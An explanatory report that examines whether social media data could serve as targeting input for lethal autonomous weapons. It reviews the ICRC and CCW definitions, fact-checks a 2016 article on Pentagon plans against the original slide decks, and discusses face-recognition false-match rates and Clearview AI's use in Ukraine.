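# Social media data as targeting input for lethal autonomous weapons

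## What autonomous weapons are and where social media data could enter

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Armed forces have had simple ones for decades and use them mostly against missiles, radars and ships. They also collect social media data, and software helps their analysts turn posts, contacts and group memberships into names, places and estimates of who may be a combatant. These two practices developed separately, but since a 2016 news report on Pentagon plans, people have worried that they could be combined, so that a person's posts help determine what a weapon attacks on its own. How realistic that is depends largely on what counts as an autonomous weapon and what counts as social media data.

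### Weapons that select, software that advises

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, gives a detailed working definition in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). After activation, the weapon's sensors measure heat, light, movement, shape, speed, weight, sound or electromagnetic signals in its surroundings. The weapon compares the readings with a "target profile", an encoded description such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. If they match, it attacks. The user chooses the target profile, and usually an area and a period of time, but cannot know exactly what the weapon will strike, or when or where.

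A weapon does not need artificial intelligence to meet this definition. A landmine meets it, with a weight on a plate as its target profile. So do certain loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find something to attack, and the rapid-fire guns that defend ships against incoming missiles. A drone that only navigates by itself does not meet the definition, and neither does a missile that locks on to a target a person has already chosen, however advanced its electronics.

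A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets for people, who decide whether to attack. The ICRC also excludes these systems from its definition of autonomous weapons. They may be more consequential than autonomous weapons, but they raise a different concern, which is how much the software's output determines the person's decision.

Governments have now agreed on a working description of lethal autonomous weapons that is close to the ICRC's. A group of government experts adopted it by consensus on 4 September 2026 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty through which states discuss these weapons. It covers weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life as the result, without intervention by a human operator.

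Delegates had argued over the word "identifying". An earlier draft named only selecting and engaging, and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* lists the choice of functions among the most debated issues of a week of talks in 2025. The word has some importance for social media data, which is mainly useful for identification. Suppose a weapon selects and attacks targets by itself but relies on a separate analysis program to identify them. The weapon identifies targets only in combination with the program, and the adopted wording refers to a combination.

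### One strike, carried out two ways

Imagine that an army suspects a disused building of holding rockets, and that trucks have begun to arrive there.

In one version of the strike, software flags the building and ranks it high on a list. An analyst looks at the images, a commander decides to attack a particular truck, and a crew fires a missile that homes in on it. A person chose the truck, even if software did most of the work and people checked its output badly.

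In the other version, the commander sends a loitering munition with a profile of that model of truck, a boundary around the site and a two-hour limit. The munition attacks the first vehicle that matches, so the commander has chosen a type of truck but not the individual truck. If a baker drives the same model into the area during the second hour, the munition attacks the baker. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) has a similar case, in which a civilian bus carries soldiers for a while but is back in ordinary service by the time of the strike.

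The chair of the expert group made the same distinction shortly before the group adopted its text, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. If the people planning an attack have themselves determined a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation, the chair said the case falls outside the first rule, which covers sets of potential targets. If they have given the system a category and the system determines which members to attack, the weapon still fits the description. Ireland had objected a few days earlier that the exception for specific groups doesn't account for time. In the United Nations transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), its delegate argues that an operator's assessment of a target becomes less reliable the longer the weapon operates. That seems right, especially for targets that move.

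A human is "in the loop" when the system cannot attack until a person approves it. A human is "on the loop" when the system can attack by itself while a person supervises and can step in to stop it. According to the ICRC, almost all autonomous weapons in use have a live supervisor of this second kind, so a weapon with a human on the loop is no less autonomous under the ICRC's definition. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) point out in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that the same loitering munition may switch between attacks that a human authorises and attacks that software executes, depending on the mission. There is also disagreement about how much a person in either role must understand for their control to be meaningful.

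### The targeting cycle in six steps

The strike comes late in a process that armed forces call the targeting cycle and divide up in different ways. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, by the civilian harm monitor Airwars, divides it into six steps and follows them through a fictional war between two neighbouring countries. The story is simplified and doesn't copy any state's doctrine, but Airwars bases it on kinds of software that it says advanced militaries now use.

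1. Collection. Sensors and interception systems gather raw material, from satellite images to phone signals and posts. In the story, software scans satellite images for changes and flags twelve sites in a month. One is a disused community centre with unmarked trucks coming and going.
2. Surveillance. The army watches the flagged site more closely and logs the phones that enter it. One phone sends a text message, which the system intercepts and translates. The analyst does not speak the dialect, the duty translator is away, and the translation contains the words "launching soon".
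3. Identification. Analysts try to establish who or what they are looking at. Registration records connect the phone to a 30-year-old man called Christo. A scoring system rates him seven out of ten, which is the level at which it classes people as members of the opposing army. An analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, skips some of it and confirms the rating.
4. Selection. Commanders decide whether to attack, and what. A drone films four people loading crates into trucks, software labels them as males of military age, and the analyst recommends a strike before the convoy leaves.
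5. Strike. Someone, or something, applies force. With decision support, a crew attacks the target that a person selected. An autonomous weapon does part of steps 3 and 4 over again by itself, with its own sensors, after a person has let it go.
6. Assessment. The force examines what it hit and whom it killed, and decides whether to attack again. The findings go back into its records, and an error that nobody catches here can serve as evidence in the next round.

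An error can also affect later steps in the cycle without anyone repeating it. By the time the drone films the crates, the analyst already believes, based on a score, that a member of the opposing army is on the site and, based on a machine translation, that a launch is near. Both beliefs affect how the analyst interprets the crates, although neither is visible in the footage.

### What social media data is, and what it is not

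Social media data means posts, images, contacts, group memberships and metadata from social platforms and messaging apps. Metadata is information about a communication, such as its time and recipient, rather than its content. Social media data includes both data that anyone can read and data that an armed force has bought, intercepted or seized. News reports often fail to distinguish it from other records from the same phone, but the differences matter for judging what information a system had.

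| Kind of data | What it contains | How armed forces usually come by it | Is it social media data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public posts | Text, images, comments, open profiles and follower lists | They read or copy what anyone can see | Yes, and it is also open-source intelligence, meaning intelligence from publicly available material |
| Private messages | Message contents, closed groups, contact lists | Interception, seized devices or access through a company | Yes, if they come from a platform or messaging app; ordinary text messages do not count |
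| Phone metadata | Who called whom, when, and roughly from where | Network operators or interception | No |
| Advertising data | Device identifiers, app use, often location | Purchase from data brokers | Mostly no, though social apps produce some of it |

Each kind of data is unreliable for a different reason. People choose what to show an audience in a public post, which may be a joke, a quotation, a fake or an attempt to protect themselves from their neighbours. A call record shows that two phones were in contact, but not why. Advertising data tracks a device, which may have passed to someone else.

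Christo's file in the Airwars story mixes social media data with other kinds. The social media data includes two Facebook posts that software classed as possibly endorsing the opposing army, and two Telegram posts that it classed as sympathetic to his own country's military. It also shows that about 20 percent of his Instagram followers and 30 percent of his Facebook connections belong to the opposing army. The rest of the file includes phone metadata showing six calls to members of that army, and three sightings near a base from hacked street cameras. A phone's location and an intercepted text first set off the alarm. A headline saying that an army had targeted Christo over his posts would therefore be partly true at best, and nobody could say how true without knowing how much each item counted towards the seven.

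### Two points of entry

A target profile has to describe something that the weapon's sensors can measure. A drone's sensors cannot detect a political opinion or membership of a Telegram channel, so a person or a program must first convert social media data into a description of a place, a type of object or a person's appearance. That conversion can happen before or after launch.

Before a weapon is launched, social media data can influence its target list. Posts may draw attention to a building or raise a person's threat score, which is software's numerical estimate of how likely that person is to be a combatant. Photographs of vehicles posted online could also, in principle, be used to train software to recognise those vehicles. No individual post used in training singles anyone out, but mislabelled pictures could still lead to mistaken attacks much later.

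If posts lead analysts to put a particular truck on a target list, and a person then orders a missile to follow that truck, the weapon is not autonomous under the ICRC's definition. The most direct way for a post to lead to a strike is through decision support and an ordinary weapon. Social media data enters an autonomous attack only when it affects the weapon's target profile, search area or hours of operation. A person can set these without changing the weapon's classification. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft since replaced by the same expert group's 2026 text, stated that a system remains an autonomous weapon even if a human operator sets the parameters of the target.

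Social media data is mostly about people, but the autonomous weapons now in use have target profiles that represent military objects. In August 2026 the ICRC asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose target profiles represent people. The draft that states were considering at the time did not include this prohibition.

After launch, a weapon could in principle receive updates drawn from social media, such as a new location or a changed search area. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), published on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*, Aurel Sari describes a network of sensors and weapons in which one sensor captures data, an analytical engine processes it, and the engine's output becomes an input for a weapon. Sari does not discuss social media, but a stream of posts could supply the data in place of the sensor.

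Sari's main concern is what counts as part of such a weapon system. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which would have excluded, for example, a weather station that sends data to a missile battery able to fire without it. The adopted phrase, "operating together", is looser. The chair said it has the same meaning, but Sari doubts this. On Sari's reading, an analysis tool that is capable of feeding data to an autonomous weapon might count as part of the weapon, and states might then have to give it the legal review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires for new weapons. That could bring software for analysing social media posts under weapons law.

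Updates would help with Ireland's problem by replacing stale assessments with fresh information, but they would also remove the pause in which a person could check that information. The GGE on LAWS tried to limit this in its 2025 draft, under which states should ensure that a system cannot significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention. An update that an officer reads and approves would seem to satisfy that provision, but a program that writes its conclusions straight into the weapon's instructions would be much harder to defend.

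### Why most military AI informs and does not fire

Most documented military AI is used well before a strike. Drawing on defence policy papers and two operations, King (2024) argues in *Digital Targeting* that armed forces have mainly used AI to process data for intelligence and targeting, and only secondarily to automate weapons. This is largely because phones, satellites and drones produce more material than analysts can read, and software can sort, translate and match it quickly. Advisory software also leaves the formal decision with an officer, so an armed force can adopt it without first settling whether a machine may decide to kill.

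King wrote before the developments of 2025 and 2026. Autonomous functions in drones have become more prominent since, but the broad picture has held up reasonably well. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) sorts AI in the use of force under four headings: autonomy, which includes weapons that select targets; insight, which means drawing inferences from data; decision-making, which means recommending or selecting courses of action; and management, such as coordinating a swarm of drones. Social media data fits most naturally under insight. The classification doesn't show how many systems fall under each heading, and armed forces have reasons to keep quiet about their weapons.

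Sources differ on how to classify these systems. Human Rights Watch places Lavender, an Israeli system that scores people as likely combatants, in the insight category. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list it among "AI-powered lethal autonomous weapon systems" because their definition includes software that only advises on lethal force. They define the category broadly because advisory software can influence a killing without carrying it out, and a narrow definition would leave such software outside oversight. But the broader label doesn't show whether a person or a machine chose the target, which is the first thing to establish when assessing a claim that social media data feeds autonomous weapons.

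## The 2016 report on Pentagon plans, checked against the documents

The best-known claim that social media posts will guide autonomous weapons comes from the journalist Nafeez Ahmed's 2016 report, *The Pentagon is building a ‘self-aware’ killer robot army fueled by social media*. Ahmed wrote that the US military planned autonomous weapons that would rely on predictions from social media when deciding whether to kill, with little human involvement. The threat assessments would come from huge collections of data, including blogs, websites and posts on Twitter, Facebook and Instagram. According to Ahmed, the Pentagon thought it would be feasible within fifteen years for machines to plan missions, select targets and carry out attacks on their own.

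Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, had denied something close to this in March 2016. He told a *Washington Post* columnist that the United States would "not delegate lethal authority to a machine", except in cyber or electronic warfare, though he added that a rival with fewer reservations might force new decisions. Ahmed said that Work had "lied" in this denial.

Ahmed's main source is Tangney's *Human Systems Roadmap Review* (2016), a deck of 53 slides. Two other decks cover autonomy in general. Bornstein's *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (2015) presents the plans of the Pentagon's research network on autonomous systems, and Zacharias's *Autonomous Horizons* gives the view of the Air Force's chief scientist. All three are public. Ahmed quotes Tangney and Bornstein mostly accurately, so the dispute is mainly over what the quoted phrases refer to and whether they belong together.

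### Two subjects in one slide deck

John Tangney directed a division of the Office of Naval Research and chaired the Human Systems Community of Interest, a network of research managers from the armed services and the Office of the Secretary of Defense. Tangney and Zacharias appear in the programme of NDIA's *Human Systems Conference* (2016), a meeting of defence companies and officials in Virginia that February.

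The community studies how to select, train and protect people in military work, and how to build machines they can use. Tangney's slides cover a personality test for recruits, an exoskeleton for soldiers carrying heavy loads, and an experiment that exposed rats to jet fuel and aircraft noise to see whether the combination damages hearing. The subjects are so varied that two of them can easily appear in the same deck without being closely related.

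Ahmed gives the budget of the "new human systems project" as $450 million. Tangney gives that figure as the budget of the whole community, including the work on rats and recruits, and doesn't break it down. In Ahmed's report, the figure comes just after a description of the Human Terrain System, a $725 million Army programme that sent social scientists into Iraq and Afghanistan, and a reader could easily take it as the cost of the social media work or of the weapons.

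Slide 6 lists five "building blocks" of the Third Offset, the Pentagon's strategy at the time for using technology to keep an advantage over rival powers. The fifth is networked autonomous weapons that can keep working under cyberattack and jamming. The list sets priorities for the whole department, so on its own it would show little about Tangney's community.

Slide 7 gave Ahmed stronger grounds for writing that these researchers saw themselves as contributing to autonomous weapons. Tangney matches the community's own research to the five blocks on that slide, and the entry for autonomous weapons includes "Systems that can take action, when needed". However, Tangney gives no detail on how such a weapon would choose a target or what information it would use.

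Officials weren't consistent about the word "autonomous", either. Work called the fifth block "autonomous weapons" in November 2015, according to the Pentagon's news service (Pellerin, 2015). In a speech a month later, the label was "semi-autonomous weapons", according to the summary in MITRE's *Third Offset Strategy*. In Pentagon usage, a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected. Zacharias used "semi-autonomous" at the same conference where Tangney used "autonomous", and gave the Small Diameter Bomb, a guided bomb, as the example. It isn't clear whether Tangney meant something more ambitious or copied an older version of the list.

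Social media appears forty slides later, on slides 47 to 52, in a research area called "Human Aspects of Operations in Military Environments". The aim is to understand the people in an area of operations and predict how they will react. Tangney lists research on social networks around Daesh (Islamic State) and Novorossiya (the separatist project in eastern Ukraine), machine translation for threat warnings, and models to forecast "novel threats and critical events" 48 to 72 hours ahead. One goal is "predictive, autonomous analytics", so the deck does use "autonomous" in connection with social media, but to describe software that analyses data.

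No slide connects this research to the autonomous weapons on slides 6 and 7. The list of partners is some further evidence that the two were separate. Tangney's community worked with the Pentagon's autonomy network on human-machine teams and testing, but its partner for social network analysis was the network on countering weapons of mass destruction.

There is also a technical reason to doubt Ahmed's account. The weapons on slide 6 are meant for "communications-denied environments", where jamming has cut their links, so they could not receive a live feed of posts there. Posts could still shape their instructions before launch, but Tangney describes no work on converting posts into a target profile.

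Ahmed presented the combination of the two subjects as something the document "reveals", but it is an inference from finding both in the same file. The slides are only a summary, so its absence from them doesn't prove that nobody had thought of it.

### Quotations that lose their context

Several of the article's most alarming phrases refer to something more ordinary on the original slides.

| Phrase on the slide | How Ahmed uses it | What it refers to |
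|---|---|---|
| "truly think and act like people" (Tangney) | Autonomous weapons that imitate human thought | Simulated people, mainly for training exercises |
| "Autonomous control of multiple weapon systems with fewer personnel" (Tangney) | The Pentagon's ultimate goal | The expected benefit of one project, in which a single operator directs several vehicles |
| "I/W" (Tangney) | Irregular warfare | Probably "indications and warning", meaning early signs of a threat |
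| "System self-awareness" (Bornstein) | Self-aware robots | A long-term research trend, which Bornstein doesn't explain |
| "crowded military & civilian areas" (Bornstein) | Lethal operations in tight urban environments | The problem of operating unmanned vehicles close to other traffic |
| "Collective Defeat of Hard and Deeply Buried Targets" (Bornstein) | Part of a final objective to hand most military operations to machines | The title of one of seven pilot projects |

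The agents that "think and act like people" are simulated participants in military training, though the phrase sounds like a description of a robot soldier. Military trainers distinguish live simulation, in which real people use real equipment, from virtual simulation, in which real people use simulators, and constructive simulation, in which the people are simulated too. In the full phrase, Tangney calls them "constructive agents", and another slide describes them as playing friendly or enemy forces. A pilot training against a computer-controlled squadron benefits if the squadron behaves like human pilots.

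The agents were meant for more than training. Tangney writes that they should "support training & ops", and the updated 2017 deck mentions "operational applications" and teamwork between people and machines. Some of this software could therefore have ended up advising a real crew. Software that advises a crew is still different from a weapon that selects people to kill, and none of the slides on these agents mentions social media.

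The project behind the second row of the table is closer to weapons. It let one operator direct six unmanned vehicles in a simulated defence of a base, and the next goal was twelve. Tangney does write of "weapon systems", so Ahmed did not invent the military purpose. But the project was meant to make automated control of the vehicles easier for the human operator to follow.

Zacharias also uses the term "self-awareness" and explains it as "system health". A machine should detect corrupt data or a failed communication channel, much as an aircraft monitors its engines. Bornstein may have meant something more ambitious, since the neighbouring items include "common-sense knowledge via intuition", but the bullet point has no explanation that would confirm this.

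### A shorter path from information to attack

Bornstein never mentions social media, so the autonomy roadmap can support only the weapons half of Ahmed's claim, which it does to some extent. For the far term, Bornstein lists machines that are aware of the commander's intent, and includes "smart munitions" among the uses for teams of autonomous systems. One Air Force project was working towards a demonstration where three small drones would search for and track a target without user interaction. Search and tracking make up a large part of the targeting cycle, but Bornstein's description of the project doesn't include an attack.

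The most relevant passage in Ahmed's article comes from a version of *Autonomous Horizons* that Zacharias presented in March 2016. Ahmed quotes a slide on the Air Force laboratory's plans for 2020, which includes the phrase "Machine-Assisted Ops compressing the kill chain" (roughly, the targeting cycle). The slide describes one system that identifies threats and recommends actions, and another that combines ("fuses") intelligence reports from different sources and cues an analyst. By 2030 the laboratory hoped to have platforms that would deliver surveillance and "weapon effects" together. The February 2016 version doesn't contain this slide, so this report relies on Ahmed's account alone for it.

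If Ahmed quotes the slide correctly, the slide describes decision support. Ahmed calls the system a lethal autonomous weapon system, arguing that the analyst comes at the end of an automated process and does little more than authorise the kill. That label is wrong under the definitions of the International Committee of the Red Cross, but the concern behind it is reasonable. The plan for 2030 is also vaguer and could include a weapon that attacks by itself.

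Zacharias included some arithmetic that supports the concern. Suppose that a person is right 90 percent of the time and a machine 85 percent. If both look at the original information, and it is enough for one of them to be right, they fail only when both are wrong:

1 − (0.10 × 0.15) = 0.985, or about 98 percent reliability.

If the machine looks at the information first and the person sees only what the machine passes on, both have to be right:

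0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765, or about 77 percent.

In the second arrangement, the pair does worse than either would alone. The first figure is optimistic because it assumes the two err independently and that the right answer wins whenever they disagree. Still, an analyst who receives fused intelligence with a recommendation attached is closer to the second arrangement than to the first.

Air Force officials presented this as a way to help people decide. In written testimony to Congress in November 2015, the U.S. Air Force (2015) described its laboratory's vision for 2020 as "the right balance of human and machine capability". In his February slides, Zacharias included the phrase "Human in ultimate control" and warned that autonomous decisions can lead to "high-regret actions", with high risk where force is involved. In the U.S. Air Force's *AF releases vision for development of autonomous systems*,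 Mica Endsley, the previous chief scientist, called human decisions on the use of force "a fundamental requirement". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Restoring the Asymmetry* reports that Work promised in a speech that the aim was to speed up human control of forces, and that nobody was trying to build Skynet, the machine intelligence of the *Terminator* films.

These are statements of intention from people with an interest in reassuring the public, and Work's statement in March had been conditional. Pentagon Directive 3000.09 also let senior officials approve exceptions. So the documents don't rule out autonomous weapons that kill. But Ahmed had no good basis in them for calling Work a liar, because research that could lead to such weapons is compatible with a policy of not yet delegating the decision to kill.

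### What the social media research was for

The social media research did have uses close to combat. Tangney's list of projects on slide 50 includes "Social Media Fusion to alert tactical edge Soldiers" (those nearest the fighting), recognition of a "person of interest" and that person's connections, and facial recognition through smart glasses. Another slide describes planners, analysts and decision-makers using "kinetic and non-kinetic means", where "kinetic" is the military word for physical force.

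Together, these items suggest that a soldier could look at a stranger and learn from a display who the person is and whom they know, perhaps with help from social media. Tangney doesn't describe the items as a single system, and the roadmap still lists the alerts and smart glasses as research. Ahmed reads "persons of interest" as potential targets. They could be, but soldiers might equally want to question, follow or avoid them, or detain them at a checkpoint. This slide is probably the most important in the deck for assessing social media as targeting input, and the information it describes is meant for people rather than weapons.

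The same project list includes using social media for humanitarian aid and disaster relief. Its goals for analysis are to reduce analysts' workload and to "inform" the choice between courses of action. Ahmed paraphrases this as a need to replace human input with automated models. Tangney did not write about reducing analysts' scrutiny, although a lighter workload may well have that effect.

Tangney's best-documented example is a demonstration at Trident Juncture 2015, a large NATO exercise that ran for about two weeks from late October. The analysts collected and sorted more than 2 million relevant tweets, including those from six months of baseline analysis. During the exercise, they worked through more than 20,000 tweets and 700 Instagram posts. The baseline gave them an idea of normal traffic, so a burst of hostile messages would stand out.

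The stated purpose was strategic communication, which means managing what an organisation tells the public and how audiences respond. NATO wanted to know in real time how people were talking about the exercise and who was spreading hostile stories or trolling. The users included headquarters staff, NATO's military information centre and a public affairs office. Tangney reports that the tools were quick to learn, cost a quarter as much as commercial ones and needed half the personnel. He gives no error rate for the software that assessed tweets or for any other social media tool in the deck.

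The other success story is Scraawl, a program the Army and Navy jointly funded to monitor social media as events unfold and pick out rumours, viral images and suspected fake accounts. It was again meant partly for messaging, such as countering hostile stories, and partly for learning "what the crowd knows" during a crisis. But Tangney also reports that it had moved into the open-source tools of US Special Operations Command and into a "Combat Zone Tool Kit" for several commands. Special operations forces carry out raids as well as information campaigns, and Tangney doesn't explain what they did with Scraawl, so its use in targeting is possible but undocumented.

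### Seven blogs to monitor

Ahmed's strongest example comes from a related study of blogs. Ahmed, the only available source for this part, reports that Nitin Agarwal of the University of Arkansas at Little Rock led the main team behind the social media analysis at Trident Juncture. Agarwal had funding from Navy, Air Force and Army research offices and worked with NATO. The team looked for a network of blogs that spread "anti-NATO and anti-US propaganda", identified seven as important nodes, and said they "need to be further monitored".

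Several of the seven sites belonged to pacifists. One was run by War Resisters' International, which is committed to nonviolence, and another belonged to Maikel Nabil Sanad, an Egyptian campaigner against conscription whom the White House had supported. There were also some Spanish-language sites opposed to militarism. The team extracted 635 identifying details from the whole network, including 65 email addresses and 67 phone numbers.

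Ahmed treats this as a preview of false positives in targeting, which is partly right. But War Resisters' International does oppose NATO, so a program that searches for influential critics of NATO works correctly when it finds the site. The error occurs if someone later treats "influential critic" as meaning "threat". Better software wouldn't prevent that, because the problem is the category people chose.

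The recommendation was to keep watching the blogs, and Ahmed has no evidence that anyone considered force against the bloggers. But Ahmed points out that the same kind of contact details can help identify targets for drone strikes. Such records tend to outlast the study that produced them. A list of hostile blogs with phone numbers attached could be harmless in a public affairs office but dangerous in a war zone, where the next analyst might not know why a name was on it.

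### Work's case for instant analysis

About five months after Ahmed's article, Work himself argued publicly for the military use of social media. Defense One's *Here’s How the Pentagon Wants to Use Social Media On the Battlefield* describes an October 2016 talk about the 2014 downing of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over Ukraine. Investigators had needed more than a year to assign blame. The Pentagon hired Orbital Insight, a company that mostly analyses satellite images for businesses, to test what machine learning could find in open sources.

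Work showed the results as a chain of evidence:

- A photograph on Twitter showed the aircraft taking off.
- The website of *Paris Match* had a picture of a Russian SA-11 missile launcher near the village where the aircraft came down, with a serial number, date and time.
- Bellingcat, a group that investigates with open sources, had published the same launcher at the same place.
- Another image on Twitter showed the trail of a missile at the time of the attack.
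- A rebel leader claimed responsibility on the Russian network VK, in a post that soon disappeared.
- YouTube had a picture of the launcher on its way back to Russia with a missile missing.

"Learning machines did this without any human interaction," Work told the audience. The strategist Peter W. Singer replied on Twitter that Bellingcat did exactly this, and had already done it in this case.

Singer's objection substantially limits what the demonstration shows. One source in the chain was Bellingcat's own page, where people had already identified the launcher and worked out the location. The event was also famous by 2016, so anyone looking for evidence knew which day and which weapon mattered. The demonstration shows that software could gather and line up such material quickly, but not that it could have recognised the launcher as important in July 2014, among thousands of other images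 of military vehicles and without the human investigators' work.

Work nevertheless wanted to use the method widely. It would give early warning of "gray-zone operations" (hostile acts short of open war, such as the arrival of unmarked Russian soldiers in Crimea) and provide "new means of going after terrorists". The military was already using social media posts for strikes. Defense One describes a 2015 strike on an Islamic State building about 22 hours after airmen noticed a fighter's post. The goal now was to reduce the delay between collection and usable intelligence from a day to nothing.

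Ahmed could have made a better case with Work's speeches than with Tangney's slides. In November 2015, according to Pellerin, Work had proposed to put all five building blocks, including learning machines and autonomous weapons, "on a single network where everything is learning at the speed of light". Eleven months later, his main example of a learning machine was one that analyses Twitter, VK and YouTube. Taken together, the two speeches describe a network that includes both software that analyses social media and weapons that act on their own. Work did not say that the software would direct the weapons, and at the time he was insisting on human control. But the architecture would make it possible, so Ahmed had better grounds for worry on that point than the evidence he gave.

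### What became of the research

The research did not advance quickly after 2016. Tangney's 2017 *Human Systems Roadmap Review* repeats most of the social media slides, including those on persons of interest and smart glasses, with small changes of emphasis. The opening vision now refers to "explanatory" analytics instead of "predictive" ones, though "predictive" still appears on other slides. The review also adds the goal of countering adversaries' messages. It still lists autonomous weapons as a focus area and still does not link them to social media.

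According to the self-assessment in the 2017 deck, progress on unstructured text was "slow but steady", machine translation was improving slowly, and there were "No capabilities to assess video". Investment was "low" in forecast models and in the analysis of threatening groups online, and "very low" in countermeasures. A year after Ahmed described an army of robots fuelled by social media, the research managers could not process a large part of what people post. They asked for more money, partly to learn about people's "pattern of life", the daily routines that analysts also study before a strike.

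The whole research area was gone by the time of the U.S. Department of Defense's *Human Systems CoI Roadmap 2020* (2020). The community had three areas left, and even the roadmap's comparison of the old and new structures omits the fourth. The roadmap gives no reason. A shift in priorities may have contributed, since in 2019 the Air Force dropped a separate line of research on detecting and characterising people as it turned from counterinsurgency towards powerful rival states.

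Some of the work continued under human-machine interfaces, where the roadmap has a line for "Socio-Cultural Analytics". The clearest example is a dashboard for identifying bots, automated accounts that spread messages. Analysts tried it at the naval exercise Baltops in 2019, after a year of development that cost $300,000. Two of its three named contacts, Liz Bowman and Rebecca Goolsby, had belonged to the social media group of 2016. Its purpose was again to understand and counter hostile information campaigns. But notes to another slide mention a NATO group that studied how to exploit social media "for immediate operational impact", without explaining what the impact would be.

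The project to have one operator manage several vehicles grew over the same period. In trials in Australia in 2018, one person managed 16 or 17 unmanned vehicles, five of them real and the rest simulated. The software included an interface for weapons, and participants suggested uses such as base defence and escort. The roadmap describes no social media input.

These roadmaps cover only the research that one Pentagon network coordinated and could publish. Classified programmes and tools that a command bought for itself wouldn't appear in them. Interest in combining public data with secret intelligence continued elsewhere. A fact sheet by the Air Force Research Laboratory, AFRL (2022), lists a goal to fuse "massive amounts" of surveillance material and publicly available data. The next goal is to "exploit targets in denied areas", and autonomy appears under a separate heading further down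 the page.

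## Linking posts to a person and a place

Plans to fuse public data with other intelligence depend on linking posts to people, objects and places. An armed force has to work out who is behind a post and where that person is now. If the post matters because of an object in it, such as a building or a missile launcher, the force has to establish what the object is and whether it is still there. A location can be out of date within a week, even if the identification is still correct.

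### From an account to a person

Suppose a fighter's brother posts a photograph of him from an account the whole family uses, on a phone registered to their father. Software could correctly match the phone to the father, the writing to the brother or the face to the fighter, and an analyst could still identify the wrong man.

Posts can be linked to the wrong person or place in many other ways. Several people may run a militia's channel, and accounts change hands. People post old photographs, or pictures of strangers that they found elsewhere. An impersonator can open an account under someone else's name and fill it with that person's pictures.

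A face on a profile is weak evidence of who runs the account, because anyone can copy a face from social media, a conference page or a company website. Fingerprints and irises are harder to steal, according to *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026). Patrick Grother works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face recognition software.

### What a large face search returns

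Face recognition software converts a face into a list of numbers and compares it with the list for another face to produce a similarity score. The system's owner sets the threshold for a match. In verification, the software compares two images, such as a live photo of a traveller and their passport photo. In a search, it compares one image with every image in a collection, called a gallery. Some searches return only candidates who score above the threshold. Others return a ranked list for a person to review, and that list has a top candidate even if the person sought isn't in the gallery.

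Each comparison in a search is another opportunity for a mistake, so the expected number of false matches is the number of faces searched times the false-match rate. With 10 million faces and a rate of one in a million:

10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10 false matches.

The analyst gets about ten wrong names, plus the right one if that person is in the gallery and the software finds them. This is a simple case of the base-rate problem, which also affects threat scores.

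NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives the chance of at least one false match as 1 − (1 − f)^N, where f is the false-match rate and N is the size of the gallery. In this example the chance is 99.995 percent. The formula doesn't fit every product, because a significant minority of search algorithms work differently, and some keep their false positives roughly constant as the gallery grows. An owner can also require a higher score for a match, but the system will then miss more of the people who are in the gallery.

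The false match rate also depends on whose faces the software compares. In Grother's results for one algorithm at a fixed threshold, the software falsely matched men aged 20 to 35 born in Poland about once in 24,000 comparisons, and men of the same age born in Ghana about once in 1,550. False matches tend to involve people of the same sex, age and origin, so a gallery of young men from one region will usually produce more false matches for a young man from that region than a mixed gallery of the same size. This affects armies because they mostly search for young men.

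Face recognition works very well under good conditions. Grother put a 2004 portrait of himself into a gallery of 12 million other people and searched for it with later photographs. The algorithms of 2026 ranked the portrait first even when the search photograph showed him in full profile. But a poor image can match the wrong person instead of matching nobody. Grother shows a blurred face image of 32 by 24 pixels that gets a high score against a stranger.

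Human review catches some of these errors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* warns that it may not catch enough, because the software is often better than people at comparing faces and makes its mistakes on the hard cases. The paper counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026. In one of them, police held Porcha Woodruff for eleven hours over a carjacking. She was eight months pregnant, and the suspect in the surveillance footage was not. Anyone who compared her with the footage could have seen the error, and police had far more time to do so than a soldier at a checkpoint would have.

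### Clearview AI in Ukraine

The largest known wartime use of face search on social media pictures is in Ukraine. Clearview AI, an American company, copies photographs of faces from the web and sells access to a search engine for them. Days after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, its chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, offered the service to Ukraine for free. Clearview already had more than two billion images from Russian social media sites such as VKontakte. Pictures posted by Russian soldiers and their families helped to identify members of the invading army.

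Ukrainian agencies' use of Clearview AI grew quickly. *Seeing Through the Fog of War* gives an early count of 200 accounts at five agencies and just over 5,000 searches. Bergengruen reported in *Ukraine’s ‘Secret Weapon’ Against Russia Is a Controversial U.S. Tech Company* that by November 2023, more than 1,500 officials at 18 agencies were using the tool. They had made at least 350,000 searches and identified more than 230,000 Russian soldiers and officials with its help.

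Officials used the tool to name the dead, look for infiltrators at checkpoints, build war crimes cases and check people who had lost their papers. Prosecutors for Crimea relied partly on family photographs on Russian social media to identify 198 children whom Russia had taken. Bergengruen does not describe any use of the tool to select targets for attack. However, privacy advocates told her that officials were reluctant to explain how they used it and how long they kept the data.

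The accuracy of these identifications is much less clear than their number. Clearview claims 99.85 percent accuracy. Biometric Update's *Clearview enters NIST biometric accuracy test with a splash amid image struggle* reports results consistently above 99 percent in a NIST test, but that test was of verification, where the software compares one image with one other, which is much easier than searching billions of images.

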